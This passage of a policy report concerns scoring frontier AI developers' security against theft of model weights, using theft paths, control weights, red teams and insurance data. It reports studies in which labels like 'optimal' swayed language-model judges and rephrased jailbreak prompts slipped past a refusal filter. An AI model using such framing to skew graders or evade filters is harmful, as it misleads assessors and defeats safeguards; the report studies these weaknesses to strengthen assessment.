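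In the seven-control example, where the attacker is OC4, supplier checks and guarding together carry 41 percent of the risk-change weight. Experts are likely to differ on the most influential numbers, which are those for suppliers and guards. They would mostly agree on staff login security, but it carries only 3 percent. An assessor who wants a repeatable score should therefore collect evidence on the guards and suppliers before refining anything else.

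Ratings also depend on what the thief wants to steal. In the 2026 RAND study of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, whereas the 2024 study gave bribery the lowest score for OC1 and OC2. Two assessors may think they disagree about bribery when they are rating the theft of different assets.

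### Links and written rubrics

Deciding which controls counter which attack behaviour also takes judgement, even for specialists with a good catalogue. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) needed to link 44 ATT&CK techniques to controls for software supply chains. From 437 candidate links, they kept only those that a manual review and at least one automated method both supported. Two of the researchers then judged the remaining links independently and disagreed on 26, which a third resolved. An assessor working alone would not have known that those 26 links were debatable.

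Written rubrics help, but they vary in precision. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* grades security features of cloud platforms and similar products as minimal, partial or significant for each ATT&CK technique. The grade depends on how much of the technique a feature covers, how quickly it acts and, for detection, how accurate it is. Significant protection, for example, means high coverage in real time or close to it, while partial protection means medium to high coverage with a delay of hours or days.

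Some features fall between the grades. For example, a feature with medium coverage that acts instantly fits neither description exactly, and the rubric doesn't define "medium" or "high" numerically. When a feature gives significant protection against only a minority of a technique's variants, the assessor should lower the grade, but how far "is left to the discretion of the assessor".

The grades for response are more clearly defined. A product is graded minimal if it supplies information for an investigation, partial if it contains the incident, and significant if it removes the threat. Assessors can observe which of these a product does, so two of them are likely to choose the same grade, at least before they adjust it for coverage.

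A difference of one step on such a scale can noticeably change a control's weight. In the invented FedRAMP-style table used earlier, configuration settings had a grade of 1 against phishing and carried 39 percent of the score. Because phishing has the highest heat value, an assessor who gave them a 2 would raise that share to 46 percent, level with log review.

### Language models as assessors

Using a language model might remove differences between assessors, because it can apply the same instructions to every developer at little cost. The published tests give mixed results, and several used models that are now out of date.

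Malacaria and Zhang asked four language models to choose controls for seven attack graphs within a budget. The models' choices came close to the best plan an exact solver could find on the four simpler graphs, but fell clearly short of it on the larger ones.

The models did worse at judging plans than at making them. Each model graded eight anonymous plans per budget from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). Lower risk should earn a higher grade, so a perfect correlation between grades and calculated risk would be −1. The correlation was −0.87 on the smallest graph but only −0.27 on the largest.

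Labels strongly affected the grades. Malacaria and Zhang included a deliberately bad plan, which averaged 1.76 without a label. When they labelled it "optimal" and changed nothing else, its average rose to 3.44. The optimal plan averaged 4.82 without a label and 0.44 less when they labelled it "poor". The mislabelled bad plan beat the unlabelled optimal one in 26 percent of comparisons. That share rose to 71 percent when the instructions no longer defined risk and asked for a number instead of a category. A developer that describes itself as "SL4-ready" in its documents could therefore influence a language model's grades without improving any control.

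The models also needed to see the paths to rate the optimal plan above one that picked the individually strongest controls. With the controls' names hidden but the graph shown, the optimal plan averaged 4.77 and the simpler plan 3.77. Without the graph, the simpler plan scored highest at 5.42, and the optimal plan fell to 4.31. The judges were ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, and newer models may be less easily swayed. Anyone planning to use a model as a judge can easily repeat the label test on it.

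Language models can also read incident reports and pick out the ATT&CK techniques that the attackers used, which an assessor could then link to controls. Haque and colleagues tested 29 automated methods on 90 reports about three major attacks, and counted the controls each method would miss:

| Method | SolarWinds, of 35 controls | XZ Utils, of 32 | Log4j, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest missed by any method | 8 | 8 | 8 |
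| Language model given likely techniques as context | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| The same, with additional training | 14 | 23 | 8 |

Even the best result for each attack missed more than a fifth of the controls, and the method that did best on Log4j missed most of the controls for XZ Utils. Some errors came from confusing techniques with very similar descriptions, such as developing an attack capability and obtaining one. Such a mistake is harmless if both techniques lead to the same controls, but a missed technique can leave a control with no path and so no weight. The language model in these tests, Llama-3.1-8B, is small, and a current frontier model would probably miss fewer controls. The methods did better when given more reports on the same attack, but most stopped improving after five to 15 reports.

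Repeating a prompt doesn't always give the same result. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for the payment protocol and ran each of its parts five times on the same test system. The part that follows fixed rules found the same threats every time. The two parts that use a language model found some threats in only two, three or four of the five runs.

Running one language model several times can show how stable its answers are, but the runs don't count as several assessors because they share the same blind spots. It is sensible to have language models propose paths and links, and have people accept or reject each proposal. If a language model also grades controls, it should be given the path model and the definitions, but not the developer's name or the developer's description of its own security level.

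### A protocol for repeatable scores

The evidence favours settling the paths centrally and having each assessor concentrate on the facts about a particular developer. MITRE has long worked in a similar way. Its *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA) Training Workshop* (2020) describes a shared catalogue of attack vectors, countermeasures and the links between them. Assessors search the catalogue for attacks that could apply, strike out the implausible ones, and rank the rest. By 2020, MITRE had used the method on more than two dozen US military programmes. MITRE says the catalogue makes findings consistent from one assessment to the next, but gives no measurements of this. Assessors also still have to decide which attacks are implausible.

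For model weights, a protocol could have seven parts:

1. *A shared path model.* A body that doesn't assess developers publishes the paths, the links to controls and the record of exclusions for each environment and attacker class, with a version number. Every score cites the version.
2. *A fixed level of detail.* The model splits a path only where the variants meet different controls. Assessors don't split or merge paths themselves.
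3. *Written anchors.* Each grade for each control has a description that refers to things an assessor can observe.
4. *Calibration cases.* Before a real assessment, each assessor grades several invented developers and compares the results with an agreed answer.
5. *Blind double scoring.* Two assessors grade every control separately, without seeing each other's grades or any earlier score.
6. *An agreement threshold.* If the assessors fall short of it, a third person reviews the differences, and the publisher revises any anchor that keeps causing trouble.
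7. *A range.* The published score shows the disagreements that remain.

The anchors take the most work. For three of the controls in the example, they might read as follows:

| Control | Complete | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 Outbound data limit | A test transfer shows that copying the model weights would take at least 200 days | The test gives 20 to 199 days | The test gives under 20 days, or any system is exempt |
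| C5 Supplier checks | Reviews of every supplier to the serving system are less than a year old | Every supplier has had a review, but some are older | Any supplier has had no review |
| C6 Guarding | Guards cover every entrance at all hours and stopped every test intruder in the past year | Guards cover every entrance, but a test intruder got in or there was no test | Any entrance has no guard at any hour |

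The cut-offs are illustrative. The last column counts a control as absent if it leaves even one supplier or door uncovered, since an attacker who can choose will use that gap. Two assessors who apply this rule will usually give the same grade, though an assessor might think it harsh in a particular case.

Calibration cases should include attacks that wouldn't work, because a test made up only of real threats can't identify an assessor who accepts everything. In an experiment that Mbaka and Tuma designed in 2024, participants receive a list in which half the threats are real and half are bogus, such as one that an existing protection would prevent.

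No agreement threshold is established. Aviv and colleagues took their 0.61 from a common guide to interpreting kappa, and say that nobody has validated it for the measure they used. A coefficient is useful for testing the protocol on a large batch of controls from several developers, but in a single assessment with a handful of controls, one grade would change it too much. A simpler rule for a single assessment is to send every disagreement about a control with a weight above 0.10 to the third person, and to accept the rest into the range.

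Many disagreements will be about facts, and assessors should settle those by checking rather than averaging. If one assessor says a door has a guard at night and the other says it doesn't, somebody should visit at night. RAND similarly disregarded experts' feasibility scores that directly contradicted known attacks.

### Calculating the range

The range has to be calculated from the individual grades, because two assessors can disagree about particular controls and still reach the same total. Suppose both assessors grade five controls as complete. The first also grades supplier checks (C5) as complete and guarding (C6) as partial, while the second does the reverse. With path-counting weights and half credit for a partial control, both assessors give the developer 95 percent.

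The assessors agree on the total score but disagree on C5 and C6, with each marking one control as partial and the other as complete. If both controls are partial, the score is 90 percent and the chance of theft is 0.196, while if both are complete, the score is 100 percent and the chance is 0.089. An accurate report would give a score of 90 to 100 percent and note that C5 and C6 are in dispute.

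The publisher can treat open questions about the model the same way. If its experts can't settle whether C2 belongs on the supplier path, the assessor can calculate the result both ways, since reporting only one would make the score look more certain than it is. With every control complete, the chance of theft is 0.089 without C2 on that path and 0.059 with it.

A range is less convenient than a single number, especially if a rule requires a minimum score. A cautious regulator can apply the minimum to the bottom of the range, which also gives the developer a reason to supply evidence that would narrow the range.

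### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to a fixed model is that it can lead every assessor to the same wrong answer. A path missing from the published model would be missing from every score, and the assessors' agreement would make those scores look reliable. Without a shared model, at least one assessor might have noticed the path and pointed it out.

The scanner for the payment protocol shows how an assessment can be consistent but wrong. Aviv and colleagues tested it on 18 cases in which a known threat applied to a deployment. With all its parts switched on, it missed the same four in every run, so it would have received a perfect score for consistency on those four.

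A fixed model of theft paths can also exclude knowledge that an assessor has good reason to use. When Malacaria and Zhang asked four language models for numerical grades on a graph of payment-card theft, all four favoured a plan built around end-to-end encryption of card data. The models were wrong by the formal measure, because the plan didn't cover the paths in the graph well. But end-to-end encryption is a widely recognised defence against card theft, so the error may have been in the graph.

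The objection is a good reason to let assessors add to the shared model, but not to let each of them redraw it. An assessor can calculate one score from the shared model alone and a second that includes local additions. Suppose the assessor adds prompt-triggered code execution, the path missing from the seven-control example, and assumes that it always gets the attacker into the serving system. The chance of theft with every control complete rises from 0.089 to 0.232, and the weight of the outbound data limit rises from 0.27 to 0.75. Putting the new path only in the second score keeps the first comparable with other developers' scores, while still showing readers the added risk.

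Deleting a theft path needs stricter treatment than adding one. A developer benefits from persuading its assessor that a path doesn't apply, because deleting the path removes the penalty for every gap that lies only on it. The shared model can list in advance the few acceptable reasons for a deletion, such as keeping no model weights in a building, and require evidence for each. Local additions can stay confidential, since they describe one developer's weaknesses, while the shared model stays public. If assessors keep adding the same path at different developers, it should go into the next version of the shared model.

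The publisher can also use disagreement to estimate how many paths have been missed. Two teams who haven't seen the shared model could occasionally each draw the paths for the same developer. If one team finds 12 paths, the other finds 10 and eight appear on both lists, they have found 14 between them. The formula biologists use to estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap gives 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15 paths in total, so at least one is probably still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every path is equally easy to find, whereas teams with similar training will tend to overlook the same obscure attacks.

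## Testing the weights and reporting the score

A control weight is a prediction about risk. In the seven-control example, guarding (C6) has a weight of 0.21 and staff login security (C1) has 0.03, so losing the guards should raise the chance of theft nearly eight times as much as losing the login checks. Assessors have to test this indirectly, because a direct test would mean removing the guards at several developers and waiting for thefts. Critics have long doubted that security researchers do enough of this indirect testing.

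*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to quantify security and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had taken many of their assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these assumptions hold for real systems under attack. Path-based weighting is open to the same criticism, because its importance measures come from reliability engineering, which deals with accidental failures such as a broken pump, while an attacker who gets past one control deliberately looks for the next weak one.

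Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* replies that Verendel's target was too broad. Nobody could represent "health" correctly with numbers either, but doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. Control weights would only need to support the narrower claim that they put a developer's gaps in roughly the right order.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, consider mathematical models inappropriate for ranking controls because such models don't easily capture how real attackers behave. They prefer field studies of organisations that attackers target. Their argument is strong when applied to ordinary crime, where there are thousands of victims to study. But there are far too few known cases of state theft of model weights, so an assessor has to test the parts of the path model separately.

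### Sending a red team after a stand-in

A red team can show whether the model of theft paths includes the right ones, provided the team has something safe to steal. The developer can fill a file with random numbers and store, copy and load it exactly as it does the real model weights. The file should be as large as the weights would be after compression, because random numbers barely compress further.

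Before the test, the assessor lists the paths in the model and records the bypass probabilities. The red team then tries to get the file out, and the assessor compares each successful route with the list. A route that isn't on the list counts against the model, because the controls that could have stopped it had too little weight. A route that is on the list is weaker evidence in the model's favour. If all ten routes the team finds match, the model could still be missing as many as 26 percent of the routes open to attackers, at the upper 95 percent confidence bound. Even that figure assumes the team picks routes at random, but in practice it will favour methods it knows.

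The team shouldn't see the list beforehand, or it will tend to try the listed items. But the team should probably get network diagrams and staff lists, since a patient state attacker would obtain them anyway.

Complete attempts are a slow way to check the overall chance of theft. With every control complete, the example gives a chance of 0.089, so ten independent attempts would all fail 39 percent of the time. Ten failures would be unlikely for Developer X (0.289) but would still happen 11 percent of the time for Developer Y (0.196). Most attempts also wouldn't test the most heavily weighted control, the outbound data limit (C3), because only about a quarter of attempts over the network would reach it. Starting some attempts partway along the path is more efficient, because a team that begins inside the serving system tests C3 every time.

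A failed test is also hard to interpret if the team is much weaker than the attacker in question. If six testers fail after six weeks, the report should state that the result is evidence about OC2 or perhaps OC3, not about an OC4 team of 100 with a year to work.

Companies that run red-team tests seem to suffer fewer breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). That is a reason to run them, though careful companies may simply be more likely to do so.

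### Switching controls off

A removal test compares attacks on a system with a control switched on and the same attacks with it switched off. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used a similar design on defences for language-model applications. He built four small mock chat services:

- One had no defences.
- One had only a refusal filter, which blocked messages containing known attack phrases.
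- One had only usage limits, including a maximum of five requests a second from any address.
- One had both of these, a login requirement for the tools the model could use, and a filter to remove passwords and personal data.

An automated scanner ran the same 17 attack probes against each service ten times. The table shows how many instances of vulnerable behaviour the scanner found. These counts were the same in every run.

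| Weakness | No defences | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the model's hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

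Usage limits can't detect a jailbreak, even though they removed 34 of the 40 findings and so look like the best single defence. The scanner sent its requests in quick succession from one address, so the rate limit cut off many attacks before they could work. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 attack prompts slowly, usage limits blocked none of them. He warns that a company that later relaxed the rate limit for heavy users would unknowingly bring back an unrelated weakness.

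An outbound data limit could distort a theft test in the same way. At 100 kB/s, copying two terabytes takes 231 days, so testers who stop after a month will record that C3 stopped every attempt. They should measure the rate they achieve and calculate how long the whole copy would take.

Maiorano started with an undefended service and added defences. For theft paths, the test has to start with a fully defended system and remove controls one at a time, which gives the figures that the risk-change weights are meant to predict. If the fictional developer started with no controls, the chance of theft would be 100 percent. Adding any one control would leave it at 100 percent because another path would still be open, so every control would look worthless.

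Removing one control at a time still doesn't test combinations of removals, a limitation Maiorano acknowledges in his own design. With seven controls, single removals require eight configurations, including the one with everything on. Adding every pair brings the total to 29, and testing every combination brings it to 128.

Small effects are also expensive to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a control's effect on network theft at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers in the example would need about 45 attempts with C3 on and 45 with it off, but about 2,200 of each for C1. AI agents could make the attempts. If each attempt cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy range, testing C3 would cost about $15,000 and testing C1 about $740,000. The large weights, which matter most, are the cheapest to check.

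Nobody should switch off controls around real model weights, so the test has to run in a copy of the environment, which will lack the original's forgotten exceptions and its staff's bad habits. Guards and insider programmes can't be switched off in a laboratory, so red-team trials and expert judgement are the only practical evidence for them.

### Comparing controls with insurance claims

Insurers know which of their customers suffered breaches and often which controls those customers said they had. The most useful study of this kind for control weights is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023. The company, a large insurance broker, matched questionnaire answers from its US clients with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it calculated a "signal strength":

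signal strength = chance of an incident without the control ÷ chance of an incident with it

| Control | Share of organisations that had it | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure configuration settings | 96% | 5.58 |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on individual computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Security operations centre with alerts and monitoring | 88% | 2.19 |
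| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Internal phishing exercises at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |

Signal strength is close to an observed version of risk achievement worth, the factor by which risk grows when a control is absent. Researchers could therefore test the method on ordinary crime by drawing the paths for a typical ransomware attack, calculating risk achievement worth for each control, and checking whether the resulting ranking resembles the one from claims.

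Enforcing configuration settings ranks first by a wide margin in the claims data, and the corresponding NIST control, CM-6, has the highest protection value in FedRAMP's table. This agreement on the top control between two very different methods gives some support to using borrowed weights against ordinary attackers.

However, the ratio of 5.58 depends on the 4 percent of organisations without such tools. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 organisations. If 2 percent of the others had an incident, one extra incident among the 40 would raise the ratio by 1.25.

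Marsh McLennan also tested each control in isolation, so the ratios can't be added or multiplied. A company that enforces its settings probably does many other things well, and the ratio for that control reflects all of them. Woods and Seymour cite another study in which organisations with multifactor authentication paid ransoms in 69 percent of cases, against 81 percent for those without it. A login check doesn't help anyone recover from ransomware, so the likely explanation is that organisations with multifactor authentication are more competent in general.

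Confounding can also make a good control look harmful. Financial firms buy strong controls and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. Woods and Rainer Böhme show in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can produce spurious results. In Marsh McLennan's data, requiring multifactor authentication for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85, which, taken literally, means it increased risk. Requiring it for administrators, remote logins and critical systems together scored 1.44.

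Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, including this one, and found that reducing the number of exposed systems and patching quickly were consistently the two most effective measures. They also found that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, which favours testing over checklists. But researchers mostly study what they can see from outside a network, so the lack of findings about a control such as staff vetting is weak evidence about its value.

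Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports, from later claims data, that each 25 percent increase in the share of computers with detection software was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. If the effect compounds, full coverage is associated with a 34 percent lower chance than none. Such steady gains make sense if criminals attack whichever computers they happen to reach, but they don't justify giving partial credit for partial coverage against a thief who can look for the one unprotected server holding model weights.

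In *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs*, Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues (2026) also tried to derive whole paths from data, using 281 weaknesses found at 22 small firms. For seven of the eight areas of security they studied, the most likely path ran from exposed equipment or data to stolen credentials to unauthorised access. Leaving out any one firm never changed the leading paths. The data came from security assessments, not actual attacks, so it shows which paths assessors expect. A similar check is still worth running on control weights, by dropping each expert's estimates in turn and seeing whether the order of the weights changes.

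### Why state theft is missing from the data

State cyber operations rarely appear in insurance records. The 2020 SolarWinds attack, one of the most serious against the US government, was largely uninsured, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024) reports that most insurers exclude incidents arising from cyber war. Theft of model weights also leaves the original copy in place, with no outage or ransom note, so the victim may never know it has a loss to claim.

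Even perfect records would be too sparse. If five frontier developers went ten years without a theft, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent a year for each, and nobody could work out the effect of a single control from zero events. Claims data can support the weights at SL1 and SL2, but it provides almost no evidence about those at SL4 and SL5.

### What frontier developers disclose

The most specific public judgement of developers' overall security is second-hand. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) covers the same story but places both companies below SL3. Anthropic disputed the findings,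 saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

If Anthropic is right about access, the reviewers could judge its published claims and what people told them, but could not measure how well a control works. Anthropic's objection would be stronger if it gave a reviewer access and published the result.

Anthropic's own statements are not much more favourable. Faisal reports that the company said in its August risk report that its security was insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It also said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet meet the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new attack chains.

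Anthropic refers to RAND's levels as a goal for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's safety policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks makes sense only if competitors do the same. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists SL4 among the recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes procedures for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and deciding what access they get.

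The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses RAND's scale, recommending protection from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, ties security requirements to its own capability grades, High and Critical, so an assessor has to work out the corresponding RAND levels. Both documents describe the security that future models should have, so they don't show outsiders what either company has achieved. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies, but this doesn't show how strong its insider programme is.

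Government review has not filled the gap for outsiders. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US review of new frontier models is supposed to be voluntary, and that as of August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

For a path-based score, an outside assessor in late 2026 therefore has some inputs and lacks others:

| Input | What an outsider can obtain |
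|---|---|
| Classes of attacker and attack vectors | RAND's published lists |
| Links from controls to attack steps | Public mappings for digital controls; expert judgement for guards, staff and suppliers |
| Controls in place | A public list of ten from Anthropic, with some caveats redacted; broader descriptions from others |
| Layout: where copies are and who can reach them | Very little |
| Strength of each control | Almost nothing, such as the permitted outbound rate or results of red-team tests |

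These are enough to draw a generic path model and calculate structural importance, which needs no probabilities. Scoring a particular developer takes inside access, and without it a precise score is mostly guesswork.

### What to publish

An assessor who gets access can publish the method, the generic control weights and the shared path model, since a capable state could work them out anyway. The assessor should keep the strength of each control, the red team's routes and the developer's own paths confidential.

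It is harder to decide whether to publish the score. Publishing it informs customers and regulators, but also helps thieves identify which developer is the easiest target. If the weights are public too, an exact score can reveal a particular gap. With the risk-change weights and no partial controls, a fall of 20 points can only mean that the developer has lost its supplier checks (C5). GovRAMP avoids this by keeping its scores confidential. A better compromise for frontier developers is to publish a broad range after giving the developer a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix the worst gaps. Without a deadline, a developer could postpone publication for years.

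The report should also list the assumptions that move the result most. For the fictional developer, whose chance of theft is 0.089 if every assumption holds, the list would look like this:

| If this assumption is wrong | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Text sent to the model can't give an attacker control of the serving system | 0.232 |
| The outbound data limit (C3) is complete, and turns out to be partial | 0.164 |
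| Guarding (C6) or encryption (C7) is complete, and one is partial | 0.146 |
| Supplier checks (C5) are complete, and turn out to be partial | 0.143 |
| No one account can disable both C2 and C3, and an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over one that can | 0.131 |
| Restricted access (C2) is complete, and turns out to be partial | 0.106 |
| Staff login security (C1) is complete, and turns out to be partial | 0.097 |

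The public version can describe these in general terms and leave the figures to the confidential version. The first row matters more than any single rating, so the assessor should spend the next week of work on the missing path before rechecking the login system.

Every score also needs an expiry date. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, which seems a reasonable interval for scores too. Some events should trigger an earlier revision: a new site that holds model weights, a red-team route missing from the model of theft paths, or an AI agent able to defeat defences that previously held. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy between April and July 2026, so a score should also name the policy version the assessor used.

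### Gaming the score

If the weights are public, a developer can see which controls earn points for the least effort. Suppose the fictional developer completes C3, C5, C6 and C7 and ignores the other three controls. With the risk-change weights, it scores 89 percent, but its chance of theft is 0.232, about 2.6 times as high as with every control complete. The supplier checks earn it 20 points without improving its security, because with C1, C2 and C4 absent, an attacker can easily get into the serving system without going through a supplier.

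Something similar may have happened with insurance. After insurers made certain controls a condition of cover, more companies adopted them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organisations with target dates for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 percent in two years. Many presumably became safer, but setting a target date is much easier than meeting it. Having the common controls no longer distinguishes the safer companies from the rest.

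Minimum requirements limit this kind of gaming. If the developer had to bring every control to at least partial strength before receiving a score, the chance of theft would fall from 0.232 to 0.136. But developers may stop at the minimum for any control with a small weight, so the minimum has to be good enough to accept permanently.

It makes more sense to publish the weights and keep the tests unpredictable than to keep the weights secret. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but it would also stop honest developers from learning which gaps to fix first. The content of a test should vary as well as its date, because a developer that knows the exact test can prepare for that test alone. Maiorano's refusal filter, for example, blocked 20 percent of jailbreak prompts in their original wording but only 5 percent after a language model had rephrased them.

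Unannounced tests should not concentrate on the heavily weighted controls. Suppose an assessor runs four tests a year, each on a randomly chosen control. If controls are chosen in proportion to their weight, the staff login system has about a 10 percent chance of being tested in a year, and the developer can neglect it and probably not be caught. If every control is equally likely to be chosen, the chance is 46 percent. A few senior people still have to know about each test in advance, so that guards don't hurt a tester and nobody calls the police. The managers whose controls are being tested should not be told.
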